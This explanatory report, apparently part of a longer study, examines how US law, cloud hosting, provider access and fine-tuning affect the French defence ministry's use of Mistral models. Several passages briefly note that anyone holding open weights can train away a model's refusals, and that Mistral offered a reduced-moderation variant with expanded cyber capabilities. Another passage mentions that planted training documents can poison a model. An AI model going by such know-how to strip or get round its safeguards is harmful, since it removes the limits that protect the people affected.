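
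The way agencies select targets suggests that Section 702 may have posed a greater risk to an officer's exchanges with a model in a foreign-run cloud than to stored training data. Agencies use identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers, which suit mailboxes better than a collection of maintenance reports prepared for fine-tuning. The officer's questions and the model's answers look more like communications.

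### The status of section 702 at the end of 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, along with the rest of FISA's Title VII, but collection has continued. The Congressional Research Service explains that the transition rules keep every existing order and directive in force until its own expiry date. Lawmakers and congressional aides say the FISA court gave its last yearly approval in March 2026, in an order that remains unpublished. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027.

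Providers must still obey directives they received before the repeal. Before the expiry, the Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants the law reformed, pointed out that Congress had planned for a lapse. When an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008, the surveillance court held that similar transition wording kept that law's directives binding. A provider can challenge a directive before the same court, and the government can ask the court to enforce it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court can hold a provider in contempt for disobeying its order.

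Congress may yet restore the law. On 18 November, Baratta (2026) described a plan to do so through the annual defence bill in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Negotiators had not yet decided whether to include it. The main dispute is whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. That requirement would not protect a French ministry. A bill described by the Congressional Research Service would also narrow the definition of an electronic communication service provider, which could matter to foreign customers because agencies could compel fewer companies.

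If Congress does nothing, US agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target under FISA's Title I once the March 2026 approval expires. They will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This would greatly improve protection for a private French citizen. It would help the French armed forces much less, because FISA's definition of a foreign power includes foreign governments and their components, so agencies would have little trouble showing that a French military staff qualifies.

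Title I mainly governs surveillance inside the United States, so it might not cover data that stay in France. For collection abroad, agencies rely largely on Executive Order 12333, a presidential order from 1981. The order governs the agencies' own spying and does not itself oblige companies to help, although Richard lists it among the rules that let the United States compel a provider. French hosting offers no legal protection from spying under the order.

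### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

Microsoft made the best-known statement on this question on 10 June 2025, at a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists that morning's witnesses as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector. PPC Land reports that the rapporteur asked Carniaux to guarantee, under oath, that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without the French authorities' explicit agreement. In All About Industries' English translation, Carniaux said "No, I cannot guarantee" it.

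Carniaux also said that Microsoft must hand over data if it receives a valid American order. According to ActuIA, the same testimony included an assurance that no European company or public body had been affected since Microsoft began publishing figures on government requests in 2013. News reports often left out this assurance.

The question concerned data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, a central purchasing body. heise online's *Not sovereign* describes UGAP's customers as schools, town halls and municipal administrations. Carniaux was therefore talking about a possible disclosure of civilian data, not an actual one. The CLOUD Act had already set out the legal duty, but the testimony is still useful evidence. Microsoft had been promoting its European data boundary, a commitment to keep customers' data in Europe, and its own lawyer did not say that such measures would block an American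 order.

In May 2026, Cyrielle Chatelain, the rapporteur of a National Assembly inquiry into digital dependence, asked Microsoft, Google and Amazon what they would do if an American judge upheld a demand for French data. Only Google's representative said plainly that the company complies with judges' orders in the countries where it operates. De Bilbao, for Microsoft, spoke of court challenges and offered a fuller answer in writing, while David said the situation had never arisen for Amazon. Chatelain concluded that all three would comply, which is a reasonable reading of American law.

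### Courts and conflicting laws

Providers do contest orders. De Bilbao told the inquiry that Microsoft has a contractual duty to challenge demands for customers' data made under the CLOUD Act or FISA, and that it had won a case in an American federal court over a FISA order. A company that sells to governments has a strong commercial reason to fight. Microsoft fought for four years over the Dublin emails, but it lost the underlying point when Congress changed the law.

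A provider can also argue that disclosure would break another country's law. The CLOUD Act created a procedure for this, but only where the other country has signed an agreement with the United States under the Act. The United Kingdom and Australia have signed one, but France does not appear to have one in force. A provider with French data would therefore have to rely on comity, the principle that courts should weigh the interests of other states. De Bilbao relied on comity several times at the hearing.

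Comity, the respect courts give to other countries' laws, has rarely stopped American courts from ordering disclosure that French law forbids. A 1968 French law, known as the blocking statute, forbids people to give foreign authorities economic, industrial or technical information if doing so would harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. Two aircraft makers owned by the French state cited it in the 1980s to resist producing documents in an American lawsuit over a plane crash. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that American courts could still order production despite the statute, though judges must consider France's interests when deciding whether to do so.

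Under French criminal law, someone entrusted with a defence secret who discloses it faces up to seven years in prison, compared with up to six months for violating the blocking statute. A provider with employees in France would have to take the heavier penalty seriously, and an American judge might too. EU data protection law also restricts transfers abroad, but only of personal data.

The weakness of all these rules is that they punish a disclosure in France without cancelling the order in the United States, so the provider has to choose which law to break. A company with its headquarters and most of its assets in the United States will usually have more to lose there. French prosecutors can act only if they learn of the disclosure, and a secrecy order makes that unlikely.

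France has therefore put more effort into steering sensitive data towards providers that foreign orders should not reach. SecNumCloud serves that purpose, but Richard cites an estimate by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, that qualified services cost 25 to 40 percent more than unqualified ones from the same provider. In December 2025 the Senate committee backed a bill to extend the requirement for sensitive data to larger local authorities from 2030.

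European states make similar demands of foreign companies. Google told the inquiry that it receives about 15,000 requests a year from French authorities and answers 80 percent of them. De Bilbao pointed out that the EU's 2023 regulation on electronic evidence lets a member state order a cloud provider to produce data regardless of where they are stored. The comparison weakens any complaint that the CLOUD Act is uniquely aggressive. But a defence ministry would still be concerned that another state could obtain its secrets, even if such legal powers are common.

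### What the providers' figures show

The three companies gave the inquiry different kinds of figures:

- Microsoft said it had never disclosed data from a European public administration, and reported one case involving a private company in the previous three years.
- Amazon said it had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States, and that its statement took account of secret requests.
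- Google said American law prevented it from giving exact FISA figures and pointed to published ranges, such as 0 to 500.

Philippe Latombe, the inquiry's chairman, doubted that companies could count secret requests so exactly, and said that if these statements were right, the CLOUD Act and FISA would serve no purpose. The second point is too strong, because both laws could be very useful for getting data from private email accounts without ever being used to get a government customer's data. Amazon's answer could also be consistent with Google's, since a statement about disclosures of one kind of data is different from a count of the orders a company has received.

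The better reason for caution is that the witnesses could swear only to what they knew, and a company's staff in Paris might never learn of a secret American directive. Google's representative said that the French team had nothing more precise than the published ranges, and De Bilbao twice disclaimed expertise in this area. The figures are good evidence that ordinary criminal orders rarely reach European public bodies, but much weaker evidence about intelligence directives.

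No publicly known case shows an American cloud provider handing over an allied military's data under either law. Amazon's statement covers governments, which should include their armed forces, and Microsoft's presumably does too. American agencies have spied on French leaders by other means. In 2015 WikiLeaks published documents indicating that the National Security Agency had intercepted the communications of three French presidents. Those documents are evidence of interest in an ally's secrets, but they do not show that a cloud company was involved.

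### The four hosting arrangements

The four arrangements for hosting a model differ in whether the company is under US jurisdiction and whether it can access the data, which are the first two premises of the argument. The ratings in the last column are an assessment based on those two factors, and no court has ruled on any of these services.

| Arrangement | Under US jurisdiction | Able to reach readable data | Exposure to a US order |
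|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-run cloud (Azure) | The operator | The operator, unless technical measures prevent it | High |
| French-run cloud on foreign software (S3NS, Bleu) | The software supplier, and perhaps the operator's French owners | The French operator | Low |
| French cloud (NumSpot) | Perhaps the operator or its owners | The French operator | Low |
| Ministry-run machines (Asgard) | The hardware supplier | The ministry | Very low |

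All four premises can hold for the foreign-run cloud. Data in a disconnected version of Azure would be harder to reach, because Microsoft would lose its routine access. The ministry would still have to check that no remote maintenance link or copy in another data centre restored that access.

When a French company runs a cloud on American software, the American supplier is under US jurisdiction but should have no data to hand over. De Bilbao told the inquiry that Microsoft owns no shares in Bleu and has no operational control of it, and that Bleu's services are physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. Google said that its only formal role in S3NS is an observer's seat, without a vote or veto. A US order to Google for data on S3NS's servers ought to fail because Google does not possess or control that data. An order to tamper with a software update would be far more drastic,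 and the CLOUD Act's clause on stored data does not provide for it.

The French owners may also be exposed to American law. Thales and Capgemini both do a great deal of business in the United States. If an American court had jurisdiction over Thales, a prosecutor could argue that Thales controls S3NS and must produce S3NS customers' data. Thales would have good replies, including that the data have no connection with its American business, and the scenario is remote for a French defence group holding French defence data. Still, it suggests that French ownership lowers the risk without removing it. The same reasoning applies less strongly to NumSpot, because Dassault Systèmes, one of its four founders, has a large American business.

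No cloud provider holds the data on ministry-run machines. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the American maker of the supercomputer Asgard, must obey American legal orders. But Asgard is air-gapped and French citizens maintain it, so an order to the manufacturer should produce sales records and technical drawings, not military data.

### Mistral's own exposure

Mistral's business in the United States might bring it under American jurisdiction, although its American shareholders alone do not. The company opened an office in Palo Alto, California, in 2024, and Microsoft and Amazon told the inquiry that they offer its models on their clouds.

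In a 2019 white paper on the CLOUD Act, the US Justice Department said that the Act had not widened American jurisdiction over foreign companies. Whether a foreign company falls under that jurisdiction depends on the nature and amount of its contacts with the United States, and it is more likely to do so if it deliberately seeks American customers. An American office and American sales are such contacts. An American court could probably assert jurisdiction over Mistral in a case about its American business. Jurisdiction over a demand for French military data unrelated to that business would be much more doubtful, because courts usually want a connection between a foreign company's American activities and the matter before them.

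Two cases show that courts can use a company's local office to reach records held abroad. In the early 1980s, American prosecutors served a subpoena on the Miami office of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records held in the Caribbean. The bank argued that local secrecy law prevented it from producing them. An appeals court upheld fines of $25,000 a day, which came to more than $1.8 million. More recently, an Ontario court upheld an order for the French cloud company OVH to give Canadian police customer data from servers in France and elsewhere. OVH objected that French law forbade it to comply directly. The OVH case shows that a French cloud company can face the same conflict as Microsoft, although the ruling does not bind American courts.

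Neither case involved a state's military secrets, and both companies had the records. Mistral's position would depend on what it holds, which in turn depends on where the ministry runs the models:

- If the ministry used a service that Mistral hosts itself, Mistral would have the officers' questions and documents on its own machines. An order would then be legally contestable but technically easy to carry out.
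- If NumSpot or another French cloud ran the models, that company would hold the data, and Mistral would have control only if it kept access for support or monitoring.
- If the ministry ran the models on its own machines and Mistral had no remote access, Mistral would have no customer data to disclose.

The last case also appears to fall outside the wording of the CLOUD Act, which applies to companies that provide communications, storage or processing services. A company that installs software on a customer's computer isn't providing any of those for that customer. This is an inference from the Act's definitions. Prosecutors could still use an ordinary subpoena to seek Mistral's own business records, such as invoices or emails about the contract.

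A supplier's lack of access to the ministry's data therefore seems to protect the ministry better than Mistral's French nationality does. An American company that cannot log in to a machine it has delivered has less to disclose than a French company with a permanent connection to the ministry's data. Nationality still matters, because France can easily enforce its criminal law against Mistral's managers, and a French company with French staff can more easily obtain the necessary clearances.

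Several ordinary practices could unintentionally give Mistral access to the ministry's data. An engineer might take home a fault report that contains part of a classified document, or the company might keep a copy of a fine-tuned model's weights for later improvements. That copy would be in Mistral's possession, though American courts have not settled whether such weights would count as a customer's data under the CLOUD Act. If employees at the Palo Alto office could open the ministry's files from there, a court could order them to do so. The contract could prevent all of this by requiring that weights and fault reports stay on ministry systems and that only cleared staff in France have access. Its terms on these points are not public.

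## How a provider can see into or cut off a service

A cloud provider can comply with a court order for data because it can already open its customers' files. The same access lets it read data or withdraw a service for its own reasons, such as a security alert, an unpaid bill or an objection to what the customer is doing.

### The path of a request

Suppose a staff officer pastes the draft plan for a naval exercise into an assistant hosted by a cloud company and asks for a summary. The officer's computer encrypts the text before sending it, so a spy who taps the cable gets only scrambled data. The provider's server decrypts the text on arrival because the rest of the service needs it in readable form.

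The provider also checks the officer's account and logs the time, the network address and the length of the request. These records can be revealing even if nobody at the company opens a document. For instance, a burst of activity from one headquarters at three in the morning suggests something is about to happen.

Software then splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), replaces each with a number and loads the numbers into the memory of the AI chips. The provider can turn the numbers back into text because it has the list that matches them to tokens. During the conversation, the chips usually keep the model's intermediate results in memory too, so they don't have to reprocess the whole document for every new word. An administrator with full rights over the machine can copy that memory.

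Some copies last longer because many services save conversations so that users can return to them, and engineers may switch on detailed logging to trace a fault. Mistral's terms for its hosted services, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, let the company use customers' data to debug its products and to review and correct their performance. Such terms are common for hosted software, but an army that accepted them would let the supplier's engineers read its documents.

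| Access point | What the provider can see | What the provider can change or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Account system | Users' names, times and network addresses | Can lock out one user or a whole organisation |
| Memory during inference | Prompts, documents and answers | Can interrupt the work |
| Logs and saved conversations | Whatever the settings keep | Can lengthen, shorten or erase the record |
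| Administrator accounts | Potentially everything on the machine | Can change permissions or shut the machine down |
| Encryption keys | Stored files, if the provider holds the keys | Can make the files unreadable by withholding the keys |
| Updates | Whatever the new code collects | Can replace the model or alter its safeguards |

A provider can cut off a customer without reading any of the customer's data, and its contract may give it wide grounds for doing so. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), which cover models obtained through cloud companies and resellers, let Mistral suspend access if the customer breaks the terms or fails to pay, if the law requires it, or if continued use could harm anyone. Mistral must give six months' notice before it discontinues a product, but the terms set no notice period for a suspension. The ministry presumably negotiated its own conditions,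 since an army could hardly accept that its supplier may suspend access whenever use could harm someone.

### Customer-held keys

Encryption protects stored files but not documents a model is processing, because the model does arithmetic on numbers that represent words, and encryption hides the patterns this arithmetic depends on. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted data, but it is far too slow for ordinary use with large language models.

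Customers can improve on ordinary storage encryption by keeping the master key on their own device. The provider's software must then send that device a request to unlock each file. The customer gets a record of every request and can refuse further ones, which stops the provider from opening the stored files.

Even if a customer holds its own encryption keys, text is readable on the provider's machine while the model works on it. The provider can also suspend the customer's account, and the customer then loses the service and cannot reach its files, even with the keys.

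### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect data during processing as well. It relies on features that chip makers build into recent processors, including Nvidia's AI chips, and works in four steps:

1. The chip sets aside a protected area of memory that the machine's administrators cannot read.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the software in that area and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
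3. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software the customer approved.
4. If they match, the customer's computer sends the document, encrypted so that only the protected area can open it.

An administrator who copies the memory should then get nothing readable. But the customer still has to trust the chipmakers, which for most AI servers are Nvidia and either Intel or AMD, all American companies. It also has to trust the software inside the protected area. The fingerprint proves which program is running, but if that program writes prompts to an outside log, they will leak even if the chip protects its memory perfectly. Somebody on the customer's side therefore has to examine the code before it is first used and after every update.

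Physical access is a further weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing under $1,000 between the processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD chips. With those keys they could also undermine the checks on Nvidia's AI chips. Chip makers generally say their protection does not cover such attacks, but a cloud operator has the physical access needed to carry them out.

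Confidential computing is therefore more useful against a dishonest employee at a French cloud company than against an operator that a foreign state can pressure. It also can't stop the operator from cutting off the service by switching off the machine. Neither Mistral nor the ministry has said whether they use confidential computing, or whether the ministry holds its own keys.

### The prosecutor's email

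Three recent disputes are often cited as proof that customers cannot rely on American technology suppliers. The earliest began on 6 February 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order imposing sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). Such sanctions generally forbid American companies from serving the people they name. In May, the Associated Press report *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025) cited court staff who said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

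Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. His denial concerned the court as a whole, so it does not rule out the loss of one account. According to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*, Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while Khan's account was disconnected.

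Hugh Milward, a Microsoft legal director, later told a British parliamentary committee that the court, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off the email. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft then asked Parliament to correct that evidence. It is still unclear who made the decision. These accounts all agree that one official, Khan, lost a service after American sanctions, and none suggests that Microsoft read his messages.

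On 9 October 2026 the United States went further, imposing full sanctions on the court itself and giving the court and its supporters a six-month ultimatum, according to *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026). At the same time, the US Treasury's sanctions office issued a licence for certain dealings with the court in telecommunications and business software, which is reproduced in *October 9, 2026* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026). At least some of the court's American software therefore depends on a permission that the Treasury can revoke.

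A European supplier may withdraw too. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the International Criminal Court for fear of American sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). CNews is a Russian trade publication, and its report needs confirmation. If it is right, choosing a European supplier does not fully protect a customer, because the supplier may depend on American customers, banks or software. Sanctions on the French armed forces are very unlikely, but smaller disputes between allies could still make a supplier nervous.

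### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

In September 2025 Microsoft chose to cut off part of a military customer's service. On 6 August *The Guardian* had reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing a very large number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. After a review, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He added that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers.

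The Israeli military had said in August that Microsoft was not storing or processing data for it. After the cut-off, an Israeli official said the decision did not damage the military's operational capabilities. Microsoft continued its other work with the ministry, including cybersecurity.

In this case, Microsoft cut off service to enforce its own limits on use. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records and had not read the unit's files. Those records covered the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, and they supported parts of the newspaper's account. A provider that promises not to read customers' content therefore still knows a good deal about them.

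### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disagreed over what the US government could use the models for. Anthropic tried to bar their use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). The company argued that current models were too unreliable to control such weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use but wanted the models for all lawful purposes, and that a supplier should not make operational decisions for the armed forces.

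In late February the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. AFP reported that the tensions had eased somewhat by late May.

The government rejected Anthropic as a supplier, so this case is not an example of a company cutting off an army. The government argued in court that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during an operation. Anthropic answered that it had no technical way to do so once the models were running on the government's systems. If that is right, its limits depended on its contract and on how it had trained the models. The dispute provides no evidence that Anthropic read military data.

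### Holding a copy of the weights

A customer that runs a model's weights on its own machines removes most of these access points. The supplier has no administrator account there, sees no logs and cannot lock anyone out. Dotson (2026) writes in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* that this appeals to companies because they can process sensitive data behind their own firewalls without exposing it to outsiders.

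Mistral published the weights of Large 4, its biggest model, on 29 October 2026, ten months after the framework agreement took effect. Nothing public shows that the ministry uses it, but it is a good example of a model whose weights Mistral now lets customers keep.

According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, the licence lets anyone use, modify, further train and pass on the model, but companies that sell hosted access to models need a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. Internal use is free, so the ministry could run Large 4 for its own staff without asking Mistral. The case is slightly less clear for a shared installation that also served the aerospace research office ONERA, a separate legal body, but the ministry would probably not count as a hosting company if it didn't charge for access. A commercial cloud such as NumSpot would need Mistral's agreement to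 offer the model.

Cornelißen reports that the standard version of Large 4 needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that a compressed version runs on four.

Keeping control of the model means accepting lower quality. Large 4 scored 26 in late October on a general index of model ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and neither company lets customers download the weights. Large 4 may still be adequate for summarising reports or searching manuals, but the gap would matter more in difficult planning or software work.

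### When the weights are not public

Mistral also supplies unpublished weights. If a customer holds them locally, Mistral cannot shut them down remotely, but the contract may still require the customer to stop using them. Under Mistral's standard terms for models supplied through partners, the customer must keep such weights confidential. Mistral marks each copy so it can trace a leak, but says the marking gives it no access to the copy or the customer's data.

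When those terms end, the customer must stop using the model and any customised versions, destroy every copy and certify the destruction within seven days. If the ministry had accepted this duty, it might have had to delete a model fine-tuned on its own defence data when the contract ended.

Mistral AI (2026) sets further standard terms for customers that run its products on their own machines. If a subscription limits usage, the customer must report its usage every quarter. Mistral may also carry out one audit a year, on ten business days' notice, with access to the customer's premises and computer systems. The French armed forces seem unlikely to open a classified computer room to auditors on those terms, so the ministry had good reason to negotiate different ones.

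A clause allowing the ministry to keep and run its models indefinitely would be at least as valuable as a promise about where the machines are located. The clause matters less for models whose weights are published. Mistral based its licence for Large 4 on the MIT licence, which in its ordinary form has no end date.

### What the supplier still has to do

A copy of the model's weights that works today will work just as well in ten years on suitable hardware, although it will include no information from after its training data ends. The software that runs the model, however, needs security patches like any other software. The ministry's engineers can install those themselves, and much of this software is open source.

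Faults in the model's behaviour are harder to fix because they may require more training, and Mistral knows best how it trained the model. Mistral has observed that Large 4 could make cyberattacks easier, and plans to strengthen its safeguards over the coming months. Cornelißen points out that a customer running its own copy will get those improvements only by installing a new version.

A customer can give a provider access to its data by asking for help. In its terms for partner-supplied models, Mistral promises not to access customers' data, except for anything they include in a support request. To get help with a faulty model without sending Mistral sensitive data, a ministry would therefore have to reproduce the problem with harmless text or bring a cleared Mistral engineer on site.

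### Who sets the limits on military use

A supplier cannot enforce its own rules if it cannot see or stop what a customer does. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) prohibits content related to "weapons development, military and warfare" on its hosted products. It exempts open models and products that run on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. Taken literally, the policy would bar an officer from drafting an attack plan on Mistral's own platform but not from doing so with the same model on a ministry computer. Mistral may have waived the ban for the ministry.

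Developers train models to refuse certain requests, so a copy of the weights comes with some limits built in. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* reports that the model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests in tests on cyberattacks. But anyone with the weights can remove these refusals through further training, which the licence permits.

Mistral presents the customer's freedom as an advantage. Its *Introducing Mistral Large 4* argues that a provider's refusals can block legitimate security research, and that losing access during an incident can itself be a security risk. Before publishing the weights, Mistral planned to let vetted partners and state authorities test a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". Mistral profits from this argument, but Khan's experience makes the worry about losing access reasonable.

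Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, gave a more principled reason in the AFP interview, saying that the defence ministry has "considerably more legitimacy" than a technology supplier to decide how the technology is used. He asked who the company was to tell soldiers what they may do, but accepted that Mistral is responsible for choosing its customers. AFP noted that Mistral's smaller models could go into drones and other weapons, and did not report Mensch ruling out any military use, including surveillance and autonomous weapons.

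When asked about AI escaping human control, Mensch said that Mistral always deploys its systems "in environments where we can unplug them". Only the ministry can unplug a system on a machine it runs.

The French state has set some limits of its own. In 2019 Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, said that France would not entrust life-or-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. In a 2021 opinion, the ministry's defence ethics committee advised against weapons that can change their own operating rules, especially on engaging targets, and act without the military command's assessment of the situation. It accepted weapons with some autonomous functions, subject to conditions that include human control. This leaves considerable room for AI in weapons, and the committee's opinions are advisory.

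Surveillance falls mainly under French intelligence law, which requires the prime minister to authorise most techniques after an independent commission gives its opinion. Neither Mistral nor the ministry has published a limit specific to surveillance with Mistral's models. The EU's AI Act does not set one either, because it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

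Mensch's argument is strong in a democracy, where ministers answer to parliament and the courts. A company, by contrast, that can veto a bad use can also veto a legitimate one, or change its mind after a takeover. The argument is weakest where secrecy keeps parliament and the courts from knowing what the armed forces are doing. In the Israeli case, journalists exposed the use, and the supplier could check their account against its own records and withdraw. A supplier with no view of the customer's machines could not have done so. For models on ministry-run machines, checking for misuse and stopping it would fall to people inside the French state, including commanders, AMIAD's evaluators and members of parliament with access to secret information.

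## How a model is fine-tuned on defence data

Running a model on French-controlled machines protects the documents it processes. To make its models better at military work, Mistral also promised to fine-tune them on defence data, but neither Mistral nor the ministry has explained how. Fine-tuning can range from an afternoon's training on a few thousand example answers to weeks of training on an entire archive, with quite different results. Researchers in South Korea and the United States have published details of how they trained military models, which give a fair idea of what the French effort could involve and how much it might improve the models.

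### Where a general model goes wrong

Developers train general models mostly on public text. That includes plenty of military history, news and published doctrine, so a general model already answers many questions about armed forces correctly. But its training data contains very little of an army's internal paperwork.

Abbreviations are the simplest problem. In French military writing, MCO stands for *maintien en condition opérationnelle*, the work of keeping equipment serviceable, but in French hospitals it stands for medicine, surgery and obstetrics. A model chooses between the meanings from the surrounding words. A ten-page report usually provides enough context, but a two-line message may not, and the model may then write a confident sentence using the wrong meaning.

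Armies also write in fixed formats. NATO's request for medical evacuation has nine numbered lines, each with a set meaning, so that a radio operator can take it down quickly. A general model's training data probably includes that format, because it is public, but not the layout that a particular French headquarters requires for its evening report. When asked for that report, the model may produce a fluent paragraph instead.

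Errors about procedure are harder to spot. The United States publishes thousands of military manuals in English, the language that dominates most training data. A French officer who asks which office must approve an action may therefore get a well-written answer that describes American practice.

### Preparing the data

Before training a model on military text, engineers usually have to convert PDFs and scans to plain text, split it into passages, and remove duplicates and pages with no useful content, such as tables of contents. Park, In and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete account of this work in *SALUTE*. The team, from two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, started with 8,119 public US military and government documents containing about 126 million tokens.

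Removing empty sections and near-duplicates left 121 million tokens. AI models then scored 15,000 sample passages for usefulness and writing quality, and the team trained a small model on those scores to grade the rest. Discarding the lowest-scoring 15 percent left about 107 million tokens. The team set aside 1,200 passages from its manuals and news articles to test the model on text it had not trained on.

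The ministry probably has far more text than that, but would find much of it hard to combine. Rondepierre, AMIAD's director, told the parliamentary committee in January 2025 that intelligence, tactical and logistics data are stored separately under different classifications, with rules inspired by paper documents locked in safes. He called finding technical ways to bring the data together his main challenge for that year (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). Choosing the training documents is also a security decision, because a model can reveal its training data and an adversary may plant text in the documents.

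### Continued pretraining

In continued pretraining, the model repeats the exercise that originally produced it, predicting the next token, but now on military text. Suppose a manual contains the words "command post". After "command", the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the correct token and calculates a penalty, called the loss:

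loss = −ln(*p*)

The loss is about 3.0 if the model gave "post" a probability of 5 percent, and about 0.7 if it gave 50 percent. The software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to more text.

Nobody has to write questions or answers for this stage, so it can use whole archives. The model learns vocabulary, the usual structure of documents and some facts. It does not learn to carry out requests, so a model with only this training may respond to a question by adding more questions. Training on narrow text can also weaken a model's other abilities, an effect engineers call forgetting. Park and colleagues mixed in 10 million tokens of ordinary web text to limit it.

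Fine-tuning can require little computing. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Park and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on at most 117 million tokens, which would take about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. One recent AI chip, running at a realistic 400 trillion operations a second, could do that in roughly four hours. But Rondepierre told the committee that retraining a large language model for defence would tie up the ministry's entire computer. He was speaking before the supercomputer Asgard arrived, and presumably had a much larger model and much more text in mind.

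### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to respond to requests. Each training example pairs a request with a good answer. The software calculates the same loss as before, but usually counts only the tokens in the answer.

Good answers are scarce because the best people to write them are experienced officers with other work to do. Park and colleagues had AI models write 255,000 question-and-answer pairs from the manuals and from ten years of official defence news. They mixed these with 939,000 general examples, then ran a second round with only 100,000 general examples to give the military ones more weight. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes 1.6 million records that the American company EdgeRunner AI generated from military documents in a similar way.

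Machine-written examples mostly teach what the manuals contain. They are less good at teaching judgement, such as what an experienced staff officer would leave out of a briefing, because manuals seldom record it. Past requests in a defence ministry's files, together with the documents that officials approved in response, are better examples.

Training can also damage a model if its weights change too much at each step. FitzGerald and colleagues made more than 40 training runs. Two of them differed only in step size, and the model trained with steps ten times as large made more than four times as many errors on infantry questions.

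Some teams add preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers so that it becomes more likely to produce the better kind. Park and colleagues used 19,000 military pairs and 273,000 general ones. For the military pairs, an AI model wrote deliberately flawed answers to serve as the worse ones.

### Low-rank adaptation

Park and colleagues adjusted every weight in their model, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique Microsoft researchers published in 2021, trains far fewer weights.

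Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids called matrices. A matrix *W* turns one list of numbers, *x*, into another, *Wx*. LoRA leaves *W* alone and adds a correction, which is the product of two much smaller matrices. The new weight matrix is:

*W* + *BA*

Suppose *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. *B* might then have 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and *A* 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Their product has the same dimensions as *W*, so the two can be added together. Engineers call the number 16 the rank. Training changes only *B* and *A*:

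- Numbers in *W*: 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864
- Numbers in *B* and *A*: (8,192 × 16) + (16 × 8,192) = 262,144
- Share: 262,144 ÷ 67,108,864 ≈ 0.39 percent

Training fewer numbers limits the corrections LoRA can make. For example, multiplying the column (1, 2, 3) by the row (4, 5, 6) gives a matrix with the rows (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (12, 15, 18). Six numbers determine all nine entries, but every row is a multiple of the first, so the correction has rank 1. At rank 16, every row of *BA* is a mixture of the same 16 rows, so LoRA can change the model only in a limited number of directions. That is usually enough for a report format or a house style, but may not be enough for a large body of new facts.

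Engineers normally fill *B* with zeros at first, so *BA* is zero and training starts from the unchanged model. During training, the computer stores corrections and their history only for *B* and *A*. Adjusting every weight commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 384 gigabytes for a model with 24 billion weights. With LoRA, the unchanged weights take the same 48 gigabytes as for inference, and *B* and *A* would add about 1.5 gigabytes if the trained share were 0.39 percent throughout the model. Processing the text takes further memory in both cases, but LoRA training could fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip, while adjusting every weight would need at least five.

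Engineers can merge *BA* into *W* permanently or keep *B* and *A* in a separate file, called an adapter. Separate adapters might suit the ministry because a procurement office and a naval staff could use the same Mistral model with different adapters, and the naval adapter could stay on a classified machine. An adapter works only with the exact model it was trained with, so the ministry would have to train it again for each new Mistral model it adopted. It is not public whether the French work uses LoRA.

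### Published tests of military models

Evaluating a fine-tuned model requires questions it was not trained on, a way to grade the answers, and a baseline, ideally the same model's score before fine-tuning. Without a baseline, a high score may only mean that the original model was already good.

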